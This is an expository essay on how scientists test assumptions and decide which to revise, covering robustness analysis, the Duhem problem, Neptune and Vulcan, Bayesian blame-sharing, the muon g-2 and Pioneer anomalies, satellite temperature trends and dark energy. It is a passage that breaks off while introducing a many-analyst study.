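When scientists can't test a prediction directly, they can at least find out which of their assumptions it depends on. The American ecologist Richard Levins described how in a 1966 paper on population biology. He thought no manageable model could be general, realistic and precise at once, so every model would have to contain falsehoods. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and called truth "the intersection of independent lies". If the models all lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

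The usual example is a pair of equations for predators and their prey, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. r is the prey's growth rate when left alone, a measures how easily predators catch them, b is how many new predators each catch supports, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, averaging m/(ab) prey and r/a predators.

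Now suppose a farmer uses a poison that kills both at a rate k. The prey's growth rate falls to r − k and the predators' death rate rises to m + k, so the averages become

prey: (m + k)/ab   predators: (r − k)/a

If r is 1, m is 0.5 and k is 0.25, the poison leaves 50% more prey and 25% fewer predators. Ecologists call the rise in prey relative to predators the Volterra principle. It fits a puzzling pattern that the biologist Umberto D'Ancona had found in the records of Adriatic fish markets. The share of predatory fish rose during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Nets affect fish much as the poison affects insects, so less fishing should raise the share of predators.

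One false assumption in the equations is that the prey would multiply for ever without predators. We can remove it by replacing r with r(1 − N/K), where K is the most prey the land can feed. If the prey start at 40% of K, the same poison raises them to 60%, again an increase of half, but the predators fall by 75% instead of 25%. The prey still increase and the predators still decrease, but the predators' decline is three times as large.

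Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, report that Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman derived the principle from many other versions of the model. Weisberg and Reisman varied how the catch depends on the number of prey, how catches turn into births, whether predators or prey can become satiated, and whether chance plays a part. They also derived it from a different kind of model, a computer simulation of individual animals with rules for how each behaves.

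### Whether the lies are independent

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement may reflect something they have in common instead of something about the world. The predator equations show how this could happen. In both versions above, predators limit the number of prey. If the prey were instead limited by their own food supply and the predators hardly affected their numbers, the same poison would cut the prey from K to K(1 − k/r), a fall of 25%. Predators might still decline by more, but the farmer would have fewer pests, whereas both earlier versions predict more. Changing the details of how predators catch prey would not reveal this.

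Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova took the objection further in 2011. They argued that modellers draw on a shared toolbox and pick assumptions that give the result they want, so the assumptions are rarely independent. They also argued that some false assumptions always remain, so a robust result can't identify a real cause. One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how one kind of forest replaces another. Horn checked whether the assumption that dead trees are replaced immediately mattered, but left other false assumptions untested. In their view, robustness analysis can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

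Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness analysis is no substitute for data. They say it supports only the claim that if the core assumptions hold, the result follows whatever the convenient simplifications are. The farmer therefore still has to find out whether predators control his pests. Kuorikoski and colleagues also reject the demand to remove every false assumption, because only reality itself could meet it. By that standard, they say, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant wouldn't represent gravity at all.

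They also use a more modest definition of independence, under which two simplifications are independent if there is no reason beforehand to expect them to distort the result in the same way. For example, economists who study why firms cluster together have modelled transport costs both as a fixed charge per mile and as a fraction of the goods that "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both models correctly make longer journeys cost more, but their false parts are quite different. Firms cluster in both when transport is cheap enough and some other conditions hold.

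This answers the demand for perfection, but only part of the worry about shared assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that they don't know whether modellers or journals favour results that support a theorem. They bet that neither group does, because a scientist can build a reputation by showing that a rival's result is fragile. That incentive works well for details such as the shape of transport costs. It works less well for assumptions that rivals share, and Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness analysis won't help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

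## Deciding what to revise when prediction and observation disagree

When a prediction fails, scientists know that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906. A theory T rarely implies anything observable by itself, so scientists have to add auxiliary assumptions A, for instance about how an instrument works or which bodies are nearby. If T and A together imply an observation O, and O doesn't happen, it follows only that T and A can't both be true. The mistake may also be in the data model that scientists compare with O.

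One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light is a stream of tiny projectiles, which water attracts as they enter it. The attraction bends their path and speeds them up, so light should travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the speeds in 1850 and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had suggested the comparison, seems to have thought it would conclusively refute the projectile theory. Duhem argued that it showed only that Newton's assumptions, including those about how water acts on the projectiles, could not all be true. If physicists had thought it worth the trouble, they could have devised another projectile theory that fitted Foucault's result.

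When a prediction fails, physicists usually revise the assumption they can most easily give up. If a falling body doesn't accelerate evenly, they attribute this to air resistance, because changing the laws of motion would mean rebuilding a theory that works well nearly everywhere else. Duhem thought this was sensible but not compulsory. Physicists had once explained away small departures from the rule that light travels in straight lines, and optics advanced remarkably when they gave up the rule instead. He concluded that logic can't determine when to stop defending a theory and revise it. That decision takes "good sense", which he admitted is vague and which both sides in a dispute usually claim to have.

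Philosophers call this problem holist underdetermination (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart as a watchmaker does a watch and has to infer the diseased organ from the symptoms of the whole body. He was right about the logic, but just as a doctor can also order a blood test, scientists can often find separate evidence about the assumption they suspect.

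### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the mid-1840s it was about 120 arcseconds from its predicted place, or a fifteenth of the Moon's width. The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, points out that Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus by more than this, so astronomers had to subtract their effects before they could see the pattern in what was left.

The prediction depended on Newton's law of gravity and on the assumption that astronomers knew of every body large enough to matter. Some doubted the law. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel proposed that gravity acts differently on different bodies, but experiments ruled this out, according to *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014). Others wondered whether the law failed beyond Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed there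 was an unseen planet, and each calculated where it should be.

On 18 September 1846 Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory, insisting that only one position for the new planet would account for the observations (letter translated in *That Star Is Not on the Map*, 2021). Galle found Neptune on 23 September, the day the letter arrived. The planet was 52 arcminutes, a little under a degree, from the predicted place, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). Adams's earlier prediction was about 10 degrees out, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024).

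Le Verrier and Adams predicted Neptune's direction correctly, but both made the planet much too heavy and gave it a distinctly elongated orbit, though the real one is nearly circular. Smith explains that they got the direction right mostly because the observations happened to span 1821, when Uranus overtook Neptune. Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before then and back afterwards, so the date of the change shows Neptune's direction. But a heavy planet far away and a lighter one closer in have similar effects, so the same observations couldn't determine both Neptune's mass and its distance.

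Their success therefore confirmed that there was another planet in that part of the sky, but not the orbit or mass they had given it. Astronomers soon determined these from other evidence. Neptune showed a disc when seen through a telescope. Astronomers calculated its mass from the motion of its moon Triton, also discovered in 1846, and later detected small disturbances it caused in Saturn's motion.

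### Mercury and Vulcan

Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Seen from Earth, it moves by about 5,600 arcseconds per century, but most of this comes from the slow swing of Earth's axis. Correcting for that leaves 575 arcseconds. The pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859 as 38 arcseconds, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882.

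Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then told him about seeing a small object cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him in December and soon announced the discovery of a planet, which he named Vulcan. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts that Le Verrier admitted the object was too light to disturb Mercury by the observed amount, but still firmly believed in Vulcan. Astronomers looked for the planet at the times he predicted and didn't find it, and the other supposed sightings were sporadic.

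In 1895 Newcomb considered the more plausible causes of the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit and rejected them all. Many would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth or Mars in ways that astronomers would have noticed. A bulge at the Sun's equator large enough to turn Mercury's orbit would have been visible, and measurements had ruled it out.

Newcomb still had to publish accurate tables of the planets' positions, so he adopted a suggestion by Asaph Hall and changed the law of gravity slightly. If the force weakens as the distance to the power 2 + δ instead of 2, the perihelion moves forward by a fraction δ/2 of each circuit. Mercury makes about 415 circuits a century, so matching its observed motion requires a δ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the same change would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds per century. In 1903 Ernest Brown announced that δ could be at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ to be consistent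 with the Moon's motion, a quarter of the value required for Mercury.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds. It adds a turn on each circuit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians, where c is the speed of light and e, which is 0.206 for Mercury, measures how elongated the orbit is. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per circuit, or 43.0 per century. Einstein knew the figure he needed, but the formula contains no number that he could have adjusted to get it, and an earlier version of his theory had given only 18. The formula also gives extra turns of 8.6 arcseconds per century for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth. Later radar measurements agree with both, whereas Newcomb's correction, which he had fitted to Mercury, gives 17 and 10.

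### What could have told the two cases apart

In 1859 Le Verrier had good reason to expect another planet. Looking for an unknown body had just succeeded with Uranus, whereas changing the law of gravity had failed there, as it had when Clairaut tried it on the Moon's orbit a century earlier. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that astronomers also had unexplained anomalies in the motions of the Moon and two comets, and that nothing in the data showed that Mercury's anomaly was the important one.

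The cases differed in the evidence that came after each proposal. Smith argues that astronomers should accept a proposed cause only if it is "robust", meaning that they have confirmed some of its effects besides the one it was invented to explain. Neptune passed this test within weeks. Vulcan nearly failed it at the start, because the only object anyone had reported was too light. By 1903 astronomers had ruled out every other cause they could think of, so they had good reason to suspect the law itself, but nobody had a better law.

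A long failure to find something isn't always a reason to reject its existence. In the early 1930s, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, because some radioactive decays seemed to break the conservation laws. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up those laws instead. Experimenters didn't detect the neutrino until 1956, but neutrinos hardly interact with anything, so earlier experiments would have missed them even if they existed. By contrast, a planet heavy enough to turn Mercury's orbit should have shown up in front of the Sun, near it during an eclipse, or through its effect on the motions of the other planets.

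### Spreading the blame with probabilities

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes's rule to calculate how much a failed prediction should count against each assumption behind it. His example was the Moon's motion. In the 1690s Edmond Halley had concluded from records of ancient eclipses that the Moon was speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to explain this in 1787 by showing that the planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit rounder, which slightly changes the Sun's pull on the Moon. But in the 1850s Adams carried the calculation further and found that the change in the Earth's orbit accounts for only about half of the Moon's acceleration.

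Most astronomers blamed the assumption that tides and similar influences were too small to matter, rather than Newton's theory. Tides slow the Earth's rotation, so the days get longer and the Moon seems to speed up when people measure time by that rotation. Dorling asked whether astronomers had good reason to keep Newton's theory or were just being loyal to it.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, restates the calculation with an initial probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the assumption about tides, treating the two as independent. If both are true, the observed acceleration can't happen. If the assumption about tides is false, the chance of an effect of about the right size and direction is 1 in 20, whether or not Newton's theory is true. If the assumption is true and Newton's theory is false, some rival theory has to produce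 the effect. Dorling thinks at most 2% of the belief in rivals belonged to theories that would produce anything of the kind, and multiplies this by the same 1 in 20 to estimate the chance of the effect in this case.

| Newton's theory | Tides negligible | Initial probability | Chance of the observed effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.01800 |
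| False | True | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.00200 |

The products add up to 0.02006. The cases where Newton's theory is true contribute 0.018 of this total, so the theory's probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897. The probability that tides are negligible falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that Dorling already knew what the astronomers had blamed and supplied probabilities that lead to the same verdict. Swapping all the figures for the theory and the assumption would reverse the verdict. She also thinks 0.003 is far too low. The astronomers knew only that nobody had severely tested the assumption about tides, which is a good reason not to reject Newton's theory but isn't yet evidence that tides caused the discrepancy. They had to study tides to get that evidence, and it took them about six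 decades to confirm that tidal friction is strong enough.

Dorling answers that the conclusion holds even if the starting probabilities change a lot. If Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so the failed prediction still counts mainly against the assumption, even though it started out more probable. But this calculation leaves the 2% unchanged, and Dorling agrees that the 2% produces the result. He contrasts the Moon case with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories led people to expect a rise, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory.

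Mercury shows how much the result depends on which rival theories people have thought of. Dorling's figures would have suited Mercury in 1859 about as well as they suit the Moon. Newton's theory had strong support, an overlooked body was quite plausible, and hardly any rival theory would have produced the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. The calculation would therefore have wrongly favored an overlooked body as the explanation. If failed searches raise the initial probability that nothing has been overlooked to 0.99, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.75. But if half the probability assigned to rivals also goes to a theory that produces the effect, as Einstein's does, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 0.15.

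So the calculation can't replace the search for evidence, as Mayo says, and it assumes the eclipse records are reliable. But it shows why keeping Newton's theory was a reasonable response to the Moon's acceleration, and why the same anomaly can become far more damaging when someone proposes a better theory.

### Kuhn and Lakatos on holding on to a theory

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, which is a theory together with the methods, instruments and values their community shares. They treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within the paradigm. When enough puzzles remain unsolved, the field enters a crisis, and scientists may abandon the paradigm, but only if they have another to replace it.

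The history of astronomy fits much of this. Smith finds that in the two centuries after Newton published his theory, astronomers knew of no discrepancy between theory and observation during only one period, the three decades or so before Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. If they had dropped the theory at its first failure, they would have lost it long before it led them to Neptune. After they ran out of explanations for Mercury's orbit, they kept using Newton's theory until Einstein replaced it.

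Kuhn called this routine work mopping up, but Smith argues that astronomers were using the theory to discover which details of the solar system affect the planets' motions, and that each discovery made the next test stricter. Nobody could have noticed Mercury's 43 arcseconds without first using Newton's theory to calculate the other 532.

Kuhn also described successive paradigms as incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure for judging between them. The case of Mercury is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim, since Newton's and Einstein's theories both had to account for the same 43 arcseconds. Einstein had required his theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and unchanging, so he could use a discrepancy that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory as evidence for his own.

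Lahav and Massimi note that Kuhn didn't say how many anomalies justify a change. Imre Lakatos tried to give a better criterion in 1970, in response to Karl Popper. Popper thought scientists should try to refute their theories and reject those that fail, and he described the proposal of Neptune as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. Lakatos replied that scientists almost never reject a theory because of one bad result. They work on a research programme, which has a hard core they agree not to question, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions they may change, such as the number of planets. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if the predictions fail.

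By this standard, Neptune was a success for Newton's programme and Vulcan was a failure. That seems right, but astronomers couldn't have known it before they looked for the planets. Lakatos set no deadline for a struggling programme to recover, and as Mayo points out, he conceded that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively". His criterion works better for judging a particular change to the protective belt than for deciding when to give up the core. Protecting a theory is reasonable while there are untested assumptions that could be at fault and scientists are testing them. It becomes less reasonable as those assumptions pass tests that should have exposed an error. Cosmologists face the same choice today, since dark energy could turn out to be real, like Neptune, or nonexistent, like Vulcan.

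### The muon's magnetism

Physicists recently thought they might have found evidence of unknown particles, much as irregularities in Uranus's orbit had pointed to Neptune. A muon is a particle like an electron but about 207 times as heavy, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The magnet's strength depends on a number g, which would be exactly 2 if the muon were alone in empty space. Other particles that briefly appear and vanish around it raise g by about 0.1%, and physicists express this excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so if the measured value of a differs from the one physicists calculate from the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, the theory may be missing something.

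The hardest part of the calculation is hadronic vacuum polarization, the contribution of quarks and the particles made of them (hadrons). It is only about 0.006% of a but causes most of the uncertainty. Physicists can either measure how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons and convert those rates into the contribution with a standard formula, or calculate it from the equations of the strong force on a grid of points (a lattice) that stands in for space and time. In 2020 the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, a group of physicists who agree on a reference prediction, used the collision data.

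| | a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Measured average, 2021 | 116,592,061 | 41 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The 2021 average, which combined an older Brookhaven experiment with Fermilab's first result, was 4.2 standard deviations above the prediction. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) recalls that physicists took the gap as a possible indirect hint of new physics. Fermilab's final result in 2025 had an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion and agreed with the earlier measurements. *Compatibility of the Updated (g-2)_μ, (g-2)_e and PADME-Favored Couplings* (2026) calculates a gap of 261.5 ± 45.4 between the final average and the 2020 prediction. That gap is 5.8 standard deviations, which is above the five at which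 particle physicists usually announce a discovery.

By then physicists had reason to doubt the prediction. In 2021 the BMW group published the first lattice calculation of the quark contribution with an uncertainty below 1%, and it gave a higher value than the collision data had. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk measured higher collision rates than earlier experiments had. For its 2025 prediction, the Theory Initiative switched to an average of lattice results. This raised the quark contribution from 6,931 ± 40 to 7,132 ± 61, as *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) reports, and smaller revisions raised the total a little more. The gap between prediction and measurement is now 38 ± 64, well within the uncertainty.

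The physicists had a reason for choosing the calculation besides the fact that it made the problem go away, and that reason didn't depend on the muon. According to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the Theory Initiative decided not to average the collision data because the experiments disagreed too much, especially around the energy that produces a short-lived particle called the rho. Those experiments were measuring the same rates, so at least one of them must be wrong, whether or not the Standard Model is right.

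The new prediction's uncertainty is about four times as large as the final measurement's, so it is a weaker test than the measurement allows, and unknown particles with a small enough effect could go undetected. Physicists have since reduced this uncertainty. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) takes most of the quark contribution from the lattice and a small part from low-energy collision data, where the experiments agree. Its prediction is half a standard deviation from the measurement and confirms the Standard Model to 0.31 parts per million.

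In late 2026, the muon no longer gives physicists a reason to expect new particles, but they still don't know what is wrong with the older collision data. *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) sharpened the conflict by calculating a smaller, related contribution and finding it 4.6 standard deviations from the value based on collision data without CMD-3. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that the older calculations still seem perfectly valid. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) argues that most of the conflict disappears if physicists correct the collision data for mixing between the rho and the photon, which would put the fault in the data model. The Fermilab team's final report treats the question as open and says that physicists have to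 explain the conflict before they can firmly compare the measurement with the theory.

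## Re-analysing old data with better models

If physicists trace the conflict in the muon calculation to a missing correction in the collision data, they can apply it to the old records and recalculate without repeating the collisions. Scientists do this often, because a data model depends on what they believed about their instruments when they made it. When those beliefs improve, the same raw records can support a different conclusion.

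### The Pioneer anomaly

NASA launched the space probes Pioneer 10 and 11 in 1972 and 1973 and tracked them by radio as they left the solar system. The frequency of a radio signal shifts with the speed of the craft, so engineers could compare each probe's motion with the motion they calculated from gravity and other known forces. The two differed slightly, and the difference disappeared if the engineers added to their calculation a constant acceleration towards the Sun of (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. In one year, this tiny acceleration moves a probe about 435 kilometres from where it would otherwise be.

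Many people took this as a sign that gravity departs from Newton's inverse-square law far from the Sun. A duller possibility was heat. Radiation carries momentum, so a craft that gives off more heat on one side gets a push towards the other. If it emits a power Q in a single direction, its acceleration is

Q / mc

where m is its mass and c is the speed of light. For a probe of about 240 kilograms, 63 watts would be enough. The plutonium in Pioneer 10's generators gave off 2,578 watts in July 1972, so an imbalance of 2.4% could explain everything.

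Anderson, Lau and colleagues, in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, concluded that the data didn't support the thermal explanations others had proposed. One difficulty was that the acceleration looked constant, whereas the heat from plutonium halves every 87.74 years. But they had only 11.5 years of data, in which that heat falls by 9%. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* pointed out that about 30 years of usable data existed, long enough for the heat to fall by 21%.

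*Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (Turyshev, Toth and colleagues, 2012) describes what researchers found after recovering more of the old tracking data and all the telemetry (the temperatures, voltages and other readings sent home by the probes). The longer tracking record confirmed the anomaly, but an acceleration that halved in about 29 years fitted the data better than a constant one. Plutonium decays more slowly than that, but much of the push would come from heat in the electrical equipment, and the electrical power had fallen by more than half.

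The team then built a computer model of how heat flowed through Pioneer 10. No digital drawings existed for a craft designed forty years earlier, so they entered the corners of each surface by hand from blueprints. They used the telemetry to set the power of each component and to check the calculated temperatures. The model treats the acceleration as the sum of two parts:

acceleration = η₁Q₁/mc + η₂Q₂/mc

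Q₁ is the heat from the generators, Q₂ is the heat from the electrical equipment, and each η is the fraction of the corresponding heat that acts as a push. The team estimated the two fractions once from the heat model and once from the tracking data.

| | Generators (η₁) | Electrical equipment (η₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat model | 0.0104 | 0.406 |
| Tracking data | 0.0144 | 0.480 |

The heat model predicts about 80% of the push inferred from the tracking data. The missing 20% is within the model's uncertainty of 26%, which is mostly because nobody knows how years of sunlight changed the paint on the generators. The agreement is good evidence because the team didn't adjust the heat model to fit the probe's path. But with this much uncertainty there could still be a small unexplained acceleration, and the team studied Pioneer 11 in less detail.

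*On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) disputes the result, calling the anomaly a mystery and attributing only 12.1% of it, give or take 5.7, to heat. That figure is an average of two thermal models, weighted towards the estimate with the smaller stated error, and an older estimate of 6%, give or take 6, seems to dominate it. The 2012 model deserves more weight, because the team had checked it against temperatures measured on board.

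### Satellites that seemed to show no warming

Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, whose strength depends on the air's temperature. John Christy and Roy Spencer, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, combined the readings from successive satellites into one record. Wentz and Schabel's 1998 paper, *Effects of orbital decay on satellite-derived lower-tropospheric temperature trends*, reported that this record showed the air about 3.5 kilometres up cooling by 0.05°C per decade from 1979 to 1995, while surface thermometers showed warming of about 0.13°C per decade. Climate models had predicted warming at both levels, so people who doubted the models often cited the satellite record.

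Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel found that the satellites had been sinking. When the Sun is active, it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites down. According to Physics World, the pair calculated that the orbits had dropped by 1.2 kilometres a year. The instrument scans from side to side, and its slanting views take in more of the cold air higher up. To isolate the lower air, the Alabama team subtracted these views from those closer to straight down. From a lower orbit, the slanting views reach the ground less obliquely and pick up more of the warm air near it. Subtracting them then removes too much, so a sinking satellite makes the air seem to cool. Correcting for this changed the trend to a warming of 0.07°C per decade.

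Christy agreed that the effect was real, but Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate* reports that he had found three other factors that offset it and left a cooling of 0.01°C per decade. Christy, Spencer and Braswell then presented a new version, with separate adjustments for sinking orbits, instrument temperature and time of day, and found no trend.

The satellites also drift sideways relative to the Sun, which changes the time of day at which they take measurements. A satellite that first crosses the equator at 3 p.m. may, some years later, cross it at 6 p.m., when the ground has begun to cool. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz worked out their own correction for this drift. In the tropics it had the opposite sign from the Alabama team's, so the older correction had been making the error worse. Skeptical Science attributes this to a mistake in algebra.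 Christy and Spencer, who had made the comparison easier by supplying the numerical values of their adjustment, corrected their record.

| Analysis | Years covered | Trend, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama team, original | 1979–1995 | −0.05 |
| Wentz and Schabel, 1998 | 1979–1995 | +0.07 |
| Alabama team, 1999 | 1979–1997 | 0.00 |
| Alabama team, 2005 | 1979 to the early 2000s | +0.12 |
| Mears and Wentz, 2005 | 1979 to the early 2000s | +0.19 |

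The last two figures come from SCNAT's *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*, which also lists trends of 0.20 and 0.24 from two other groups. Corrections account for only part of the rise in the table. The later versions also cover more years, including the very warm 1998, and the 2005 correction added only about 0.035 to the Alabama trend.

Weather balloons had also disagreed with the climate models. Sunlight heats a balloon's thermometer, and SCNAT explains that this effect had probably shrunk as the instruments improved. Older daytime readings were therefore too warm compared with newer ones, which hid some of the warming. The satellite and balloon records had unrelated faults that distorted the trend in the same direction, which could make the balloons look like independent support for the satellites. The discrepancy with the models lasted for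 years partly because each satellite had its own calibration problems, and teams had to join the satellite records together. RealClimate wrote in August 2005 that three new papers had mostly resolved the discrepancy in favour of the models.

### Whether dark energy is changing

In 1998 two teams of astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists call the cause dark energy, and their standard model assumes that its density never changes. They describe it with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density stays constant as space expands. If w is greater than −1, the density falls. To test for change, they usually let w vary with the size of the universe, a, measured relative to its present size:

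w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

The standard model is the case where w₀ is −1 and wₐ is 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, and cosmologists use that distance as a ruler to measure how space has expanded. In March 2025 the DESI team combined three years of data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, and of type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star. The results favoured dark energy that weakens over time. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) compares the universe to a racing driver who eases off the accelerator, so that the car still gains speed but less quickly.

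The strength of this evidence depended on which collection of supernovae the team used. It was 2.8 standard deviations with Pantheon+, 3.8 with Union3, and 4.2 with the Dark Energy Survey (DES) sample. After some corrections, Type Ia supernovae have nearly the same true brightness, so astronomers can judge a supernova's distance from how bright it looks. But the nearby supernovae mostly come from older surveys with other telescopes. If those telescopes record light slightly differently, the error looks like a change in the expansion of space. The cosmologist George Efstathiou pointed out that the evidence required the calibration to be right to within 0.01 magnitudes, or about 1% in brightness, across all the surveys. Among supernovae in both Pantheon+ and the DES sample, he also found an average discrepancy of 0.04 magnitudes between the nearby and distant ones. The DES team traced this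 to improved methods and to differences in how the two collections allow for faint supernovae that astronomers miss.

Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, then re-analysed the DES supernovae. After reproducing the published result, they recalibrated the telescopes against each other with new observations of white dwarfs, retrained the model that describes how a supernova brightens and fades, and replaced an approximate formula for the effect of dust with the exact one. The significance of the mismatch with constant dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. If dark energy is constant, a mismatch of 4.2 or more should happen by chance about once in 37,000 times, and one of 3.2 or more about once in 700.

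This large change came from a very small one. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, report that what the supernovae imply on their own moved by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Each kind of data is compatible with a long, narrow band of values for w₀, wₐ and the density of matter, and the combined answer lies where the bands cross. A slight shift in one band can move the crossing point much further. (The 4.2 and the 3.2 also come from slightly different statistical methods, which may explain a little of the fall.)

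Other researchers re-measured the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies, because a supernova's brightness depends slightly on its galaxy. The new masses raised the significance for one collection and lowered it for another.

| Supernova collection | Original significance | After re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Union3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| DES | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The three collections now nearly agree, and *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), from the DES team, gives the same revised figures. This removes one reason for suspicion, since the result no longer depends much on which collection is used. But the three figures are not independent confirmations, because the collections share many nearby supernovae and all three figures rely on the same DESI data.

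Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ and the DES sample into a collection of 2,884 supernovae and found a preference of 3.3 standard deviations, or 3.1 by another method, for dark energy that changes over time. Their best values are −0.861 for w₀ and −0.60 for wₐ. With these values, the formula gives a w of about −1.16 when the universe was half its present size, rising past −1 when it was about 77% of its present size. The density of dark energy would therefore have grown at first and later begun to fall.

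Other results from 2026 point the same way, but none is decisive. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) analysed more of the information in the light that hydrogen absorbs from distant quasars, and found a preference of 2.7 standard deviations without supernovae and 3.2 with them. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) combined DESI and supernovae with quasars that appear as several images because galaxies bend their light, and found constant dark energy disfavoured by 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard model either.

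In November 2026 Schilling found cosmologists divided. Catherine Heymans, Scotland's Astronomer Royal, was "very convinced" by the DESI result. Efstathiou said the team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and that he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong. The original DES supernovae gave a figure close to 1 in 50,000, but the recalibrated ones no longer support it. Popovic and colleagues calculated that their data favour changing dark energy by odds of only about 5 to 1. Someone who first thought changing and constant dark energy equally likely should then give changing dark energy an 83% chance. If they had first given it a 1% chance, because the standard model fits so many other observations, they should raise that to about 5%.

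### Many analysts with the same data

The satellite teams disagreed for years although they were processing the same readings. To find out how common this is, researchers have given one data set to many analysts. In the best-known study, from 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of about 2,000 footballers in four European leagues and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Their estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11% lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher.

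A single question might be an unusual case, so Balazs Aczel and colleagues randomly sampled 100 studies from the social and behavioural sciences for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses, at least five per study. Each analyst received the original data and one claim to examine, and chose their own method.

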